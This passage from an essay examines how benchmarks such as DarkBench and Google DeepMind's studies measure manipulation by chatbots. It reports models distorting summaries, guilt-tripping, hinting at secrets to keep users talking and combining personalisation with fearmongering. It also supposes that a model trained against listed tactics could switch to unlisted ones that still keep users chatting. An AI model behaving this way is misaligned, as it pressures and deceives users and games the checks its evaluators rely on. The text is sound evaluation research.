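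DarkBench's averages can hide differences that matter in practice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 30% and GPT-4o averages 55%, but both reach 84% in their worst category, which is sneaking for Claude and user retention for GPT-4o. Someone who wants a reliable summary of a contract might therefore prefer GPT-4o, which changed the meaning in 52% of the sneaking tests, compared with 84% for Claude.

The reported rate of manipulation also depends on whether researchers count replies or conversations. Participants in Google DeepMind's studies exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. If each reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing a tactic, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. At 30.3% per reply, the figure would be about 84%. Tactics probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true figures may be lower, but the same results still sound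 more worrying when reported per conversation.

### Tactics that no category covers

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares definitions of manipulation to searchlights, which show some things and leave others in the dark. In one of his examples, a digital health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and tells him he should be ashamed of ordering a meal. A researcher using Google DeepMind's list could record this as an appeal to guilt, but it doesn't clearly fit any of DarkBench's six categories. A researcher who looked only for hidden influence might also miss it.

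The companion's hint that it has one more thing to say is also easy to miss. DarkBench's user retention category tests for expressions of friendship, which the hint need not include, and Google DeepMind's list covers the hint only if it counts as a false promise. De Freitas and colleagues found the hint because they read the replies before settling on their categories. Their own list is similarly limited, since it covers only what companion apps do when people say goodbye.

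For DarkBench, Kran and colleagues started with nine patterns and kept six. They acknowledge that other products may nag people or use "confirmshaming", which means wording a refusal so that people feel bad about choosing it. Because DarkBench leaves out these two, it largely tests trickery, and a model could do well on it while still putting a lot of pressure on users.

A list can also omit a tactic because the researchers built it into the experiment. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants one-sided information in every condition, including on the cards, which let them compare a one-sided chatbot with one-sided reading. But cherry-picking, which is on El-Sayed and colleagues' map, is not among the eight tactics, so a reply that misled someone by leaving out the main objection could count as free of manipulation.

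Researchers could respond by making their lists longer. In a 2021 paper that Klenk discusses, Kenton and colleagues chose a broad definition of manipulation because covering more cases should make systems safer, though they conceded that it might be too broad. Klenk worries that such definitions obscure what manipulation is. For instance, a tester who counted politeness as a manipulative technique would find manipulation in almost every chat.

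### Features that combine or overlap

Some features matter only in combination with others. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation as low risk, since there is nothing wrong with telling someone who cares about the climate that trains pollute less than cars. But they point out that it can make fearmongering more effective with an anxious person.

Suppose a chatbot remembers that a user is worried about her heart. Late one evening it accurately tells her how common heart disease is, then recommends an expensive scan. A tester who scored memory, timing and accuracy separately might find nothing wrong. On Cohen's account, the combination could be a fairly typical case of manipulation.

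DarkBench can't detect manipulation that builds up gradually, because Kran and colleagues collected only one reply to each prompt. Google DeepMind's conversations were longer, but for the main figures its researchers counted tactics reply by reply. A tactic doesn't always need a long conversation to work, however. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that the companion's hint worked about equally well after 5 minutes of chat and after 15.

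Overlapping categories cause the opposite error, because researchers may count the same fact twice. De Freitas and colleagues sometimes gave one reply two labels. The shares they report for the six tactics imply about 401 labels on 374 manipulative replies. Adding up the separate rates would give a manipulation rate of 40.1% instead of 37.4%. The difference is small, but it would grow if the categories overlapped more.

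DarkBench avoids this error within a single reply by testing for one pattern at a time, but its categories can still give extra weight to one tendency. Kran and colleagues include answering as if the chatbot were human in their description of user retention, and this is also the main idea of anthropomorphisation. A chatbot that often posed as a person could therefore lose marks in two of the six categories. But a chatbot can also score very differently on the two, as Claude 3 Opus did with 84% for user retention and only 14% for anthropomorphisation.

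Researchers who label the models' replies may make mistakes. Kran and colleagues found signs that Gemini rated brand bias more leniently in models from its own family.

### Training a model against the list

Kran and colleagues recommend using DarkBench to train dark patterns out of models. This could reduce the listed patterns, but a model might replace them with others. Suppose a company rewards a companion chatbot for long chats and then penalises guilt trips. The chatbot could learn to hint at secrets instead. Its score for guilt would fall from 30% to zero while users stayed just as long.

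Carroll and colleagues' idea of incentives explains the risk. A model penalized for one tactic is still rewarded for long chats, so it still has an incentive to use any other tactic that prolongs them. Kran and colleagues did not train a model against their benchmark, so their results are not evidence for or against such a shift. Researchers could test for it by training a model against four tactics and measuring its use of a fifth. They could also check whether people found it easier to leave. If the guilt trips disappeared but people still struggled to end the chat, the company would need to make further changes.

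Specific categories still help developers find and fix problems. A developer who learns only that a model has a manipulation score of 48% doesn't know what to change. If the problem is sneaking, the developer can compare summaries with the original texts, and if it is user retention, they can look at the model's replies about friendship. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest asking testers to provoke one mechanism at a time and using the results to train programs that detect it. They cite research in which as few as 80 labelled examples were enough to build a good classifier for unsafe text.

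The goodbye tactics are especially easy to test and correct. A company can end thousands of simulated chats, count the replies meant to keep the user talking, change the model and repeat the test. Flourish used none of these tactics in 200 replies, which shows that a companion app can avoid them.
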